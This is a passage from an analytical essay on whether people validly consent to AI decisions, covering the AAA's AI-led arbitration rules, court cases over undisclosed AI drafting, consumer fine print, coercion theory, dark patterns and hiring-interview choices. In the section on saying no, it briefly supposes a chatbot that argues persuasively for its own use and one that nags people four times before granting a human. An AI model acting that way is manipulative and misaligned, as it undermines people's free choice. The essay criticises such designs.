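The American Arbitration Association's service is a good test of these conditions, because the association set out to obtain consent and published its terms. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a claimant files online, agrees to the process and pays $2,500. The respondent then has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the claimant. If the parties' contract already provides for the association's arbitration, the case moves to an ordinary procedure.

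Both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", a draft award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing. The AI also picks that arbitrator from the association's national roster. If a party objects to the choice for a reason such as bias or lack of diligence, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI picks another.

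| Condition | In the scheme's favour | Against it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional authorisation | Both sides must opt in, and can choose an advisory award instead of a binding one | An agreement made before the dispute can also count | Strong |
| Understanding the procedure | The rules set out each step, and the parties check the summaries | The parties never see the AI's draft or its analysis of the key issues | Fair |
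| Understanding the risks | Someone considering the service can first try a simulator | The rules don't require figures on errors or on how often arbitrators change the draft | Weak |
| Freedom from control | Refusal costs little where ordinary arbitration is available | Ordinary arbitration is slower and dearer | Strong |
| Somebody who answers for the result | A named arbitrator signs the award | The parties can't sue the arbitrator or call the arbitrator to testify about the case | Fair |

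The first score would have been lower before July. Until then, the American Arbitration Association's filing software defaulted to a binding award, as the association acknowledged when it fixed the fault. A claimant in a hurry could have accepted a binding award without deciding to. Users now have to make the choice themselves.

Once both parties have opted in, neither can withdraw alone. A case leaves the platform only if both agree, if it turns out to involve more than two parties, or if the association decides that it is unsuitable. This restriction is reasonable in a dispute, because otherwise whichever party expected to lose could withdraw, but it would be a serious defect in medicine, where patients can normally stop a treatment they have agreed to. It also makes the validity of the parties' consent depend on what they knew when they opted in.

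The American Arbitration Association's descriptions of its AI are inconsistent. The product page has the heading "100% Human Judgment" and describes the AI as acting "mainly as an analytical and summarizing tool", but under the rules the parties agree to a preliminary decision by the AI. Someone who read only the product page could imagine an arbitrator who studies the file and forms a view before consulting the software. The AI actually goes first, as the association explains further down the same page.

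Parties most need to know how much the arbitrator adds, but they have the least chance of finding that out. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments on the AI's summaries, so the arbitrator has a week at most to review the draft. The $2,500 has to cover the association's costs as well as the arbitrator's pay, which may leave little reward for rewriting a long draft. Until a fix in the July release, arbitrators could move on to the amounts of an award before completing the required feedback on the key issues. None of this shows that arbitrators sign drafts unread, but permission to change a draft doesn't guarantee that someone will make the right changes. Sele and Chugunova's participants were less likely to adjust an estimate when it was badly wrong.

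The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether arbitrators have confirmed or overturned the AI's decisions. The rate of overturned decisions would be useful but ambiguous. If arbitrators changed the winner in 1% of cases, the AI could be very good or the arbitrators could be very trusting. The association could tell which by occasionally having a second arbitrator decide a case without seeing the AI's draft.

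Early users of the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had no past awards by which to judge it. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had issued none by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) explains that the association trained the system on its past construction awards. Parties could therefore expect the AI to resemble earlier arbitrators, including in any undesirable habits.

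The promised time savings have also shrunk. *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) reported the association's estimate that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. The product page now lists a time saving of 20% to 25%, which would mean about 45 to 60 days. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, the response and the three main rounds of submissions alone take 40 business days, or eight weeks. The claimed cost saving of 35% to 45% may be a better reason to opt in than speed.

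Two construction companies with lawyers can validly consent to this scheme, mainly because they lose little by refusing. The association has since opened the service to commercial disputes, where many parties will be in a similar position. But some users are less experienced. The filing form now records whether either party is a homeowner. Homeowners may never have been through an arbitration and would have more trouble understanding what the human arbitrator does.

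### When nobody agreed to the AI

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because he had improperly delegated his decision to AI. It was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). A care provider had claimed C$1,225,000 from a health authority, and the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because it had missed a 90-day deadline. His award cited three court decisions, a scholarly article and an earlier award, none of which existed. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, it also cited a real labour tribunal decision that didn't support his point.

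The court began from the premise that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to decide, according to Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer who analysed the ruling. A litigant has been heard only if the person who heard the case also decides it. On this view, the roofer whose engineer signs whatever the AI produces has not had the arbitration she agreed to.

Jeanniot gave the *Global Arbitration Review* a different account. He said he had written the award himself and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. If so, the AI never influenced who won. But the court found that he had more likely than not delegated the decision, because the invented sources were the only legal authorities supporting the award. Even by his own account, he gave the parties legal reasons he had neither found nor read. The judge added that "minimal or peripheral"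 use of AI needn't invalidate an award.

The false citations revealed Jeanniot's use of AI. An arbitrator who hands the whole decision to a more reliable AI may leave no trace, even though the parties, like the care provider, never agreed to it. As models improve, courts that look for invented cases will catch less of this delegation without consent.

Arbitrators used assistants long before AI, and a South African case shows how the parties' consent can cover that help. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls that as a trainee lawyer in 1999 he drafted an award for the arbitrator Peter Reynolds, following Reynolds's views and directions, and that Reynolds then revised it substantially. The losing company learned of the draft from Reynolds's bill and tried to have the award set aside. The Supreme Court of Appeal refused because an arbitrator may use help that the parties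 have "expressly or impliedly agreed upon", and these parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work. The court added that an assistant may never make the decision.

Milo was the assistant, so he is hardly neutral, but his distinction is sensible. He thinks the parties can give AI a larger role in arbitration, which rests on agreement, provided that they know about it and consent. The order of work also affects what they are consenting to. Milo wrote his draft after the arbitrator had formed a view, whereas the AI arbitrator produces a preliminary decision for the human to review. A party who agrees to an assistant working as Milo did has therefore not agreed to the AI's role.

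Implied agreement is a weak basis for using AI. In 1999 a company could guess that a busy arbitrator would have a junior's help. As more arbitrators use AI for research, summaries and then drafts, each step may come to seem like something the parties should have expected, although nobody asked them. An arbitrator can avoid the problem by telling the parties beforehand. According to Bloomberg Government, the association's guidance calls for arbitrators to disclose the tools they use.

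A party who suspects hidden AI use can find it very hard to prove. LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in California to overturn an award in favour of Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam. His lawyers pointed to uncited factual statements in the award that neither side had argued. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reproduces a further argument, that a law clerk had given ChatGPT one paragraph and it had classified the paragraph as AI-written. This is poor evidence, since awkward and repetitive prose is just as easy to find in awards from before AI. The unexplained facts are more suspicious, although arbitrators have also made that mistake without AI. In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, so nobody has established whether the arbitrator used AI.

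Courts have struggled with suspicions that judges relied on AI. In *FJL v TGO*, a South African dispute over two children's schooling, an appeal judge found 11 discrepancies in an earlier judgment, including a case that didn't exist. Milo reports that the appeal judge thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case but made no finding, and referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council. In Nevada, a man named Phillips sued a state judge for allegedly leaving a ruling entirely to AI. Tom's Hardware reports in *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* that a federal judge dismissed the claim because judges are immune from such lawsuits, without deciding whether the allegation was true.

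A judge who secretly relies on AI doesn't violate litigants' consent, because most people in court never agreed to be there and none of them chose the judge. The South African judge instead invoked the constitutional right to a fair public hearing before a court, which she thought a litigant would be denied if "the true decision-maker was a machine". But an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties, and secretly delegating the decision removes the basis on which they gave it.

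### When the agreement is in the small print

Most of the reasons the construction companies' consent is convincing would not apply if the same agreement were in the terms of a phone contract. Consumers could face such terms fairly soon. Bloomberg Government reported that the association expects the tool to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes, and Quinn Emanuel says parties can already agree to use it before any dispute arises.

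Few consumers understand even ordinary arbitration clauses. Sovern, Greenberg and colleagues (2015), in *"Whimsy Little Contracts" with Unexpected Consequences*, showed 668 American consumers a credit card contract that contained one. Fewer than 9% realised both that the clause was there and that it would keep them out of court. If the clause also provided for an AI to draft the award, such readers could miss that as well.

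By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, most consumers would not have authorised the AI. Their consent also fails on Millum and Bromwich's more lenient view, because someone who doesn't know the clause exists doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. A court might still enforce the clause because she accepted the contract by the usual procedure, but she would have consented only in the institutional sense.

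However, consumers may not protest. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020) asked people about buyers who signed contracts without reading them after a seller had lied about the terms. People without legal training tended to think that the buyers had consented and that courts would enforce the written terms. In *Autonomy and the folk concept of valid consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) similarly found that people thought consent was invalid when someone lacked the capacity to make a proper decision, but not when someone had that capacity and failed to use it. A customer who discovers that she agreed to an AI arbitrator may therefore blame herself for not reading the terms.

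The safeguards in the current rules would also protect a consumer less than they protect a builder. The right to refuse the AI process belongs to the respondent, but a consumer with a complaint is usually the claimant, who must agree to the process in order to file under these rules. If the company's contract named that process as the only route, she could refuse it only by refusing the contract. The filing fee is another obstacle. It is currently $2,500, the same amount that John Smith's smudged camera cost in the robot court experiments. The association would presumably have to charge consumers less.

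The company would also know far more about the AI than the consumer does. The company might take part in hundreds of similar cases and learn which arguments the AI tends to accept. The American Arbitration Association sells a simulator that produces a non-binding decision from one party's submissions. Its *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes the simulator as using the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator. A company could use it to test many versions of its argument before choosing which clause to put in its contracts. A consumer has one dispute and no reason to look at the simulator until it is too late to change the terms.

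Businesses can negotiate how AI is used in their arbitrations, but a consumer can't strike out a clause in a phone contract. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects parties to negotiate, or at least reserve, a right to opt in or out of AI-assisted procedures, and Quinn Emanuel raises the possibility of clauses that require a human arbitrator.

A California bill, SB 574, offers a much blunter solution. It would forbid arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. According to the Daily Journal, this would make the AI arbitrator virtually unusable in the state. The provision was still in the bill when Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) described the bill as near enactment. A ban would protect consumers from clauses they haven't read, but it would also stop two well-advised companies from agreeing to a cheaper procedure that both want.

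There is a respectable argument for letting people agree in advance. Once a dispute has begun, the side that owes money often gains from delay, so it has little reason to accept a faster procedure. That may be one reason the association's first award took so long. Before a dispute, neither side knows whether it will be the one that owes money, so both could reasonably prefer the cheaper process.

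A company can commit itself to AI arbitration in advance without committing its customers. Its contract could promise to accept the AI arbitrator whenever a customer asks for it, and let the customer choose an ordinary arbitrator at no extra cost once a dispute arises. By then she would have a reason to read the explanation of the AI procedure, and she would know what was at stake. The company could object that customers would choose whichever procedure favoured them. But if the AI's awards are as good as an ordinary arbitrator's, customers should have little to exploit, and the company would lose only the savings on those who refused the AI.

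## Can the design of a system coerce consent?

A person's agreement to what an AI system will do isn't valid consent if whoever asked for it left her no real freedom to refuse, even if she understood exactly what she was agreeing to. Organisations that use AI rarely threaten people openly. They more often make refusal harder, for example by closing staffed counters or putting the link to a human reviewer three screens away. Whether this amounts to coercion depends largely on what people were entitled to before the organisation asked for their consent.

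### Threats and offers

The modern debate about coercion began with a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which Kiener summarises in *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both need a baseline for comparison. Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline (what would normally happen) from a moral one (what ought to happen). In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the slave ought to be treated. Nozick thought the baseline the recipient prefers should decide. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

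Suppose a housing office has always interviewed people who apply for emergency accommodation, and now announces that anyone who refuses an AI assessment will go to the back of the queue. By the statistical baseline this is a threat, because it leaves people who refuse worse off than usual. In 20 years, when AI assessments are normal, the same announcement would leave nobody worse off than usual. If only the statistical baseline counted, the office could turn its threat into an offer by waiting. That is a good reason to prefer the moral baseline, although we then have to work out what people are owed.

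*Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* (Steel and Wendler, 2022) describes the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer's rights-based account of coercion. On this account, coercing someone means threatening to take away something they have a moral or legal right to unless they do something in return. Steel and Wendler imagine a charity that serves government-funded dinners to poor people. The organiser coerces an eligible diner if he turns her away for not bringing a bottle of wine, but he doesn't coerce an acquaintance by telling her he will cook dinner only if she brings one. Both must bring wine to eat, but only the diner has a right to the meal.

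A benefits office looks like the charity, since a claimant who meets the rules has a right to the money. But she has to fill in a form to get it, and hardly anyone would call that requirement coercive. Requiring her to accept an AI decision is different from requiring the form only if she is entitled to have a person decide. A private employer looks more like the acquaintance's host. Applicants have no right to the job, so on Wertheimer's account an employer doesn't coerce them by considering only those who accept AI screening, however badly they need work.

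According to *Payment in challenge studies*, Wertheimer also thought that coercion invalidates consent only if the person has no reasonable alternative to giving in. A small wrong may therefore leave consent valid. If the housing office unfairly charged £2 for an interview, most applicants could pay and complain later.

### Having no choice

On this account, having no reasonable alternative does not by itself make a choice coerced. In *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, Wertheimer (2014) calls the opposite view "attractive but mistaken". A patient who will die without surgery has no acceptable alternative, yet we don't say that the surgeon coerced her or that her consent is invalid. But in a survey Wertheimer reports, 81.6% of research ethics committee members agreed that volunteers are coerced if payment makes them feel they have no reasonable alternative to taking part.

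Some philosophers also think that offers can coerce. Kiener describes Joel Feinberg's view that an offer coerces if it leaves someone with no choice except to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, even if the person making the offer did nothing to cause the recipient's situation. David Zimmerman's *Coercive wage offers* (1981) is about whether offering someone a badly paid job is coercive when the alternative is starvation. His condition is narrower than Feinberg's, since he holds that an offer coerces if whoever makes it is actively keeping the recipient from something better.

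Zimmerman's condition is useful for AI because it distinguishes between two clinics that look the same to a patient. One has advertised for a dermatologist for years without success and now offers an AI diagnosis, which adds to what its patients had. The other dismissed its dermatologist before making the same offer, and so took away the alternative that would have made its patients' agreement meaningful. The condition works less well if fifty employers all buy the same screening software, because no single employer is preventing an applicant from reaching a human recruiter at the other forty-nine.

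*How Payment For Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019) argues that the two sides are using different concepts of coercion. One kind undermines consent and makes agreements unenforceable. The other, called subjection, concerns the harm to a person's interests from being subject to someone else's will. An applicant who needs work may be coerced only in the second sense. Even then, she hasn't given permission if the employer would use the software whatever she said.

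When people can opt out of a process that uses AI, some do. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that participation was about a quarter lower when researchers told jobseekers that AI would match them with employers than when they said a human would or didn't specify. The researchers were studying how AI affects the competition jobseekers expect, so some who stayed away may not have objected to AI. But an employer that counted only the remaining applicants would miss any who did.

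### Slow, expensive and bundled choices

Organisations can also keep a human route and charge more for it. They can present a £60 difference as a surcharge for a human decision or as a discount for accepting the AI, and the prices are the same either way. On Wertheimer's account, the wording doesn't matter. If people are entitled to a free human decision, the fee takes something from them. If they aren't, the cheaper AI decision is an extra option, and the organisation may reasonably pass on the cost of a person's time.

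The same fee puts much more pressure on some people than on others. A building company would hardly notice £60, but a benefits claimant might have to skip meals to pay it. A two-month wait for a human decision is also harder on someone behind on the rent than on someone with savings. If poorer people choose the AI more often, that may be because the fee and the wait are harder on them, and not because they trust it more.

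An organisation can also make accepting the AI a condition of getting something people want. A clinic might offer a scan only to patients who let its software supplier use the images to develop new products. Medical researchers have argued for years about a similar condition in some trials, which require participants to let researchers keep leftover blood or tissue for unrelated studies. The US Office for Human Research Protections ruled that this is coercive in trials that might improve participants' health. Steel and Wendler disagree, because they think research may impose conditions that serve its ethical aims, including its value to society, but not unrelated ones such as washing the researchers' cars.

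Their argument gives the clinic only limited support. They stress that keeping leftover samples poses almost no risk and helps future research, but a supplier's commercial product may carry more risk and may not help research. The clinic's records would also hide a good deal of opposition. Steel and Wendler cite estimates that between 4% and 40% of people would refuse to let researchers keep their samples if given the choice. If patients must accept both parts to get a scan, the records will show consent even from those who object to the second.

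### Defaults and dark patterns

Hiding the link to a human reviewer is closer to manipulation than to a threat, because nobody is punished for finding the link. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes one influential account, on which manipulation is influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily notice. A preselected box fits this account, but nagging doesn't, because people notice it. A chatbot that asks someone four times whether she is sure she wants a human must therefore be manipulative for some other reason, such as the pressure it applies. The encyclopedia also mentions "sludge", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for deliberately making an action harder than it needs to be.

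Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interfaces that steer people in these ways. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how well such interfaces work by offering Americans an identity-theft protection plan during what seemed to be an ordinary survey. Participants believed their own money was at stake. A control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, participants chose between accepting, which was marked as recommended, and "other options", so declining took more steps. The aggressive version added screens of information that people had to sit through, then a confusingly worded final question.

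Strahilevitz (2022) presented the sign-up rates to California's privacy regulator. The adjusted rate counts people who abandoned the survey as having declined. The last column is calculated from the adjusted rate, on the assumption that anyone who would accept the plain offer would also accept the others.

| Version | Sign-up rate | Adjusted rate | Share of sign-ups due to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
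| Plain choice | 11% | 11% | – |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% | 56% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% | 70% |

If a company used only the aggressive version, 37 of every 100 customers would agree to the plan, and the company could not tell which 11 of them wanted it. The mild version may be the greater danger to consent. It more than doubled sign-ups but provoked little backlash, unlike the aggressive version, so the company would receive few complaints that could alert it to the problem. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild version.

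Requiring an extra click seems to affect consent more than changing colours or button sizes. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave internet users a browser extension that randomly varied how websites asked for permission to use cookies. Hiding options behind an extra click was the most effective dark pattern, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. Even without any dark pattern, people accepted all cookies more than half the time.

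These rates probably overstate what would happen in a serious case. Few people care much about cookies, and a tenant facing eviction has more reason to look for the link to a human. But she may be ill or have only an hour to respond, and the link has to be somewhere she would think to look.

### Saying no to a person

A request can be hard to refuse even when it is polite and clear. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, had an experimenter ask 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over. The experimenter would take each phone out of the room "to check for some things". All but three complied. Another group only imagined the request, and 27.6% said they would comply, while 14.1% thought a reasonable person would. The students who had faced the request also reported feeling less free to refuse than the others expected to feel (3.28 versus 4.14 on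 a seven-point scale).

One remedy is to tell people that they can refuse, but this didn't significantly reduce compliance in a second experiment. The experimenter told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing wouldn't affect their participation or payment. Of these students, 83.0% handed over their phones, compared with 90.4% of those who weren't told. With only about 50 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a reduction of up to 20 percentage points. The notice did inform students, since 81% of those who received it knew they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of those who didn't. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons, which information doesn't remove.

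The pattern also appears outside student samples. Over six months in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and 16,225 agreed. People who could win a dollar for guessing the share who agreed estimated 65% on average. The police have powers that a hospital or an employer lacks, so we can't infer from the drivers how patients would respond to a question about AI. But the gap between the guesses and the actual rate suggests that people who review a consent procedure without going through it will overestimate how free others feel to refuse, and most people who approve AI consent forms review them this way.

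A doctor who asks "You're happy for the AI to look at this, aren't you?" while the patient sits half undressed will get very few refusals. The patient should find it much easier to answer the same question honestly on a form at home. Software could therefore reduce social pressure by asking for consent when no one is waiting for the answer.

People might also feel pressured if the AI asking for their consent is the one they are deciding about. In the Philippine hiring experiment, the AI interviewer phoned undecided applicants for their choice, and some may have found it awkward to turn the AI down. A chatbot that can answer objections could also argue for its own use, in the terms most likely to persuade each person. Good arguments don't invalidate consent, but an applicant who hears the AI's case for itself may hear no case for the recruiter. An employer could measure the effect by randomly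 assigning applicants to give their choice to the AI, to a person or on a plain form.

### When the choice counts against you

Choosing can also hurt an applicant if the employer draws conclusions from her choice. Jabarian and Reshidi studied this in *Choice as Signal* (2026), using data from the same experiment in the Philippines, where 78% of applicants given a choice picked the AI. They modelled how employers and applicants would behave. They measured employers' welfare by the quality of hires and how long they stayed, and applicants' welfare by how many got jobs.

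To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose that half of 1,000 applicants are strong, and that 70% of the strong applicants and 86% of the weak ones choose the AI.

| | Choose the AI | Choose a human | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Weak applicants | 430 | 70 | 500 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |
| Share who are strong | 45% | 68% | 50% |

Before the interview, an employer that notices the pattern should consider an applicant who chose a human 68% likely to be strong (150/220) and one who chose the AI 45% likely (350/780). Choosing the AI therefore counts against strong applicants, even though most of them chose it.

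The difference can decide who gets the job. Suppose strong applicants are twice as likely as weak ones to interview well, whether with a human or the AI, and the employer hires anyone whose estimated chance of being strong is at least 65% after the interview. If the employer ignores which interviewer an applicant chose, a good interview raises that chance from 50% to 67%, and she is hired. If the employer takes the choice into account, a good interview raises the chance to 81% for an applicant who chose a human but only 62% for one who chose the AI, so the employer rejects the applicant who chose the AI.

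Jabarian and Reshidi compared three scenarios with a process in which applicants have no choice. Chicago Booth reports who gains in each.

| Scenario | Employers | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Employers ignore the choice | Lose | Gain overall, because employers hire more people, including poor matches |
| Employers use the choice and applicants don't know | Gain, because they hire much more accurately | The strong gain and the weak lose |
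| Employers use the choice and applicants know | Gain slightly | The strong gain slightly and the weak lose |

Applicants gain in the first scenario because each can pick the interviewer who will make her look best, and nobody corrects for it. In the second, an applicant thinks she is only choosing her interviewer, but her choice also gives the employer evidence about her ability. By most standards her consent is defective, because she doesn't know this and it would matter to her decision.

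Telling an applicant how employers read her choice of interviewer would inform her but not remove the pressure. A weak applicant can still pick the AI and be marked down for it, or pick a recruiter and perhaps make a worse impression. She would be better off if the employer assigned her an interviewer at random. A strong applicant who prefers the AI because it is available at midnight may have to take a day off work to see a recruiter so that nobody thinks she is weak.

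The invented figures exaggerate the signal, since the real applicants who chose the AI scored only slightly lower on the tests. But the choice could disappoint weaker applicants in another way. Jabarian and Henkel found that recruiters gave standardised tests more weight when the AI had conducted the interview. People with low scores were therefore more likely to choose the type of interview that made their scores matter more.

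In Jabarian and Reshidi's simulations, overall welfare was highest when employers combined human and AI screening. Chicago Booth suggests that rules to protect vulnerable applicants might limit how employers use such data, or require them to assign interviewers arbitrarily. Arbitrary assignment would protect weaker applicants by taking the choice away from everyone. Applicants could keep the choice if it were hidden from whoever makes the hiring decision, but employers lose in that scenario, so few are likely to do it voluntarily. Hiding the choice would also be difficult when a recruiter reviews a recording of the interview.

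The problem could also arise outside hiring. In Locci and Massoni's game, the worst offenders preferred to let the computer decide an uncertain fine. If defendants could choose between a human and an AI judge, a prosecutor might therefore take a request for the AI as a hint of guilt.

### How the human alternative disappears

The option of a human decision can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. Suppose a benefits office has ten caseworkers, who each take a day on average to decide a claim, and nine claims arrive on an average day. Because claims arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, standard queueing formulas predict an average wait of about two thirds of a day before a caseworker starts on a claim. The office then introduces an AI, and nine in ten claimants choose it. The office keeps one caseworker for the remaining 0.9 claims a day. That caseworker is exactly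 as busy as each of the ten was before, but the same formulas now predict an average wait of nine days.

The wait grows because a lone caseworker has no colleagues to help when several claims arrive together. Some claimants who would have preferred a person will now choose the AI because they can't wait nine days. If enough of them do, the office may decide that the last caseworker isn't worth the salary. The office could also lose expertise, because new caseworkers learn on simple claims. If the AI decides those, there may eventually be nobody able to take over a difficult one.

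Claimants can lose the option of a human decision without anyone being coerced. Each claimant who chose the AI may have done so freely and for good reasons, but together their choices removed that option for people who never agreed to lose it. Each claimant's consent covers only her own claim, so it can't settle whether this is acceptable. If claimants are entitled to a human decision, the office has to keep enough caseworkers to provide one, however few people ask.

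Shortening the wait may cost less than it sounds. Adding a second caseworker would cut the average wait in the example from nine days to about a quarter of a day. The two caseworkers would be idle for just over half their time, but the office would still have saved eight of its ten salaries. Promising claimants a maximum wait would protect them better than promising that a human is "available", which could still mean a nine-day wait.

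### Does every choice have a design?

Defenders of these systems can reply that there is no neutral way to offer a choice. A form has to list one option first, and a surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate, its death rate, or both in some order. If some influence is unavoidable, it seems odd to object when an organisation picks the version it prefers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train on his way to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He sees a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. In the same way, an employer has to list one interviewer first, but it doesn't have to make applicants phone a helpline to get the other. Designs also differ in how much they influence people, and an organisation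 can find out how much its own design does by trying a simpler one, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did with their plain version.

Wertheimer's account, on which threats reduce people's options and offers add to them, suggests a stronger defence. If an organisation adds an AI to an existing human service, anyone who dislikes the AI can ignore it. Many people, such as carers who can only be interviewed at night, will be better off. Banning every choice made under pressure would hurt these people most, because it would take away their best option without improving the others.

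This defence is sound as long as the original option stays as it was. In the benefits office, the AI made the human route thirteen times slower. In Jabarian and Reshidi's model, having a choice changed what employers concluded about the people who made it. An option can also be harder to ignore once somebody has asked you face to face whether you want it. The defence therefore works best for an organisation that can show that people who refuse its AI get the same service they would have had without it.

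### Tests of a free choice

Lawyers ask whether consent was "freely given". A regulator or an organisation could investigate more specific questions, based on the mechanisms described above. The last column applies these questions to the Philippine experiment.

| Question | How to check | The choice of interviewer in the Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Do people who refuse keep everything they are entitled to? | Follow what happens to them | Yes, a recruiter interviewed them |
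| Is refusing as quick and cheap as the organisation can reasonably make it? | Compare waits and fees | Doubtful, since the wait for a recruiter was longer |
| Would people choose the same if the layout changed? | Swap the default and the order at random | Doubtful, since the AI phoned anyone who hadn't chosen |
| Can people refuse without having to say so to whoever wants a yes? | Offer a private form | Partly, since applicants could choose before the AI called |
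| Is the choice kept from whoever makes the decision? | See what the decision-maker receives | Probably not, since recruiters could review the recordings |

The first question matters most. If someone would lose a benefit or treatment she is entitled to by refusing, she has been threatened, and her agreement isn't valid even if the form is clear. The other questions concern degrees of pressure. The applicants in the Philippines could refuse the AI and wait another day or two, which seems a short enough delay for their consent to the interview to count. Consent might not count if refusing meant a week's delay for someone with no money for food.

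The swap test is the easiest to run because it needs only two versions of a form. Suppose 90% of patients choose an AI when it is the default, and 85% choose it when a doctor is the default. Most of them evidently want the AI, or at least don't mind it. If the second figure is 30% instead, the default determined the choice for about 60% of patients, and the hospital shouldn't say that those patients consented.

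Almost universal agreement to an AI decision is a reason to check whether people felt free to refuse, even where the form looks fair. Opinions of AI vary a good deal, so some people should refuse if refusing is easy. Drivers in Los Angeles let the police search their cars 99.98% of the time when asked, and if an office reports that the same share of claimants agreed to an AI decision, that raises the same doubt about whether they felt able to say no.

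## Can an AI decision be legitimate without individual consent?

Courts, tax offices and benefits agencies rarely let people choose who decides their case, and they never asked for permission to use human officials. If AI decisions are illegitimate merely because nobody consented to them, most government decisions are too. Political philosophers have long looked for a basis for government power other than consent, and several of their answers can be applied to AI.

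### Tacit consent

In the 17th century, John Locke held that a state has authority only over people who consent to it. Most people never swear to obey, so he argued that they consent tacitly by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or just travelling on its roads. By the same reasoning, someone who applies for housing benefit agrees to whatever method the office uses to decide claims.

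The Scottish philosopher David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that people can consent tacitly only if they think they have a choice, and most people think they were born subject to their government. A claimant who doesn't know that software decides her claim hasn't agreed to it even tacitly. Hume also imagined a usurper whose subjects live quietly under him for ten years until the rightful king returns. If living quietly in the country counted as consent, they would have consented to both rulers. Similarly, if renewing a claim counted as consent, a claimant who renewed hers every year would have consented to the caseworker, to the AI that replaced him, and to a lottery if the office switched to one.

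Hume's best-known argument compares a poor labourer, who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages, to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying, because he could leave only by jumping into the ocean. Many benefits claimants are in a similar position, since no other office will pay them. But Hume had earlier given a contrary example, as course notes from Pomona College observe. A badly wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon is bound by his word, like Wertheimer's surgery patient. Hume's reason was that everyone gains from a rule that encourages surgeons to help.

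Hume justified obedience to government by arguing that society can't survive without magistrates, and that magistrates can't do their work if nobody obeys them. On this view, a benefits office may decide claims without each claimant's consent because somebody has to decide them. That is a good reason to have an office, but it leaves open whether the office should use people or software.

### Could accuracy give an AI authority?

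In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is justified if people are more likely to act on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by using their own judgement. This "normal justification thesis" would seem to give a more accurate decision-maker a better claim to authority. But Raz adds that the matter mustn't be one, such as whom to marry, where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

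Suppose Anna, who is self-employed, would calculate her tax correctly in 80% of years, and the tax office's AI is right 97% of the time. She ought to pay what she owes, and she is more likely to do so if she follows the AI. By Raz's test, its assessments have authority over her.

Even on the theory most favourable to accuracy, that authority varies from person to person, so a good average doesn't give an AI authority over everyone. An accountant who gets her own tax right 99% of the time does worse by deferring to the AI. So does someone with foreign income, if the AI is right about such cases only 70% of the time and she is right 85% of the time. They may have reasons other than the AI's accuracy to pay the bill, such as keeping the tax system orderly.

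The test also fits some official decisions better than others. A tax bill instructs Anna to pay, but a refusal of benefits withholds money from the claimant, and it is hard to see how that helps her act on her own reasons. The caseworker is the one who follows the AI. An accurate AI may well have authority over him in Raz's sense, but that would not by itself give it the right to decide whether the claimant can pay her rent.

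Accuracy can't show who has the right to decide when several candidates are equally good. If a private company built software that assessed tax as well as the tax office does, the company still wouldn't have the right to bill people for it. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues more generally that Raz's thesis doesn't capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate.

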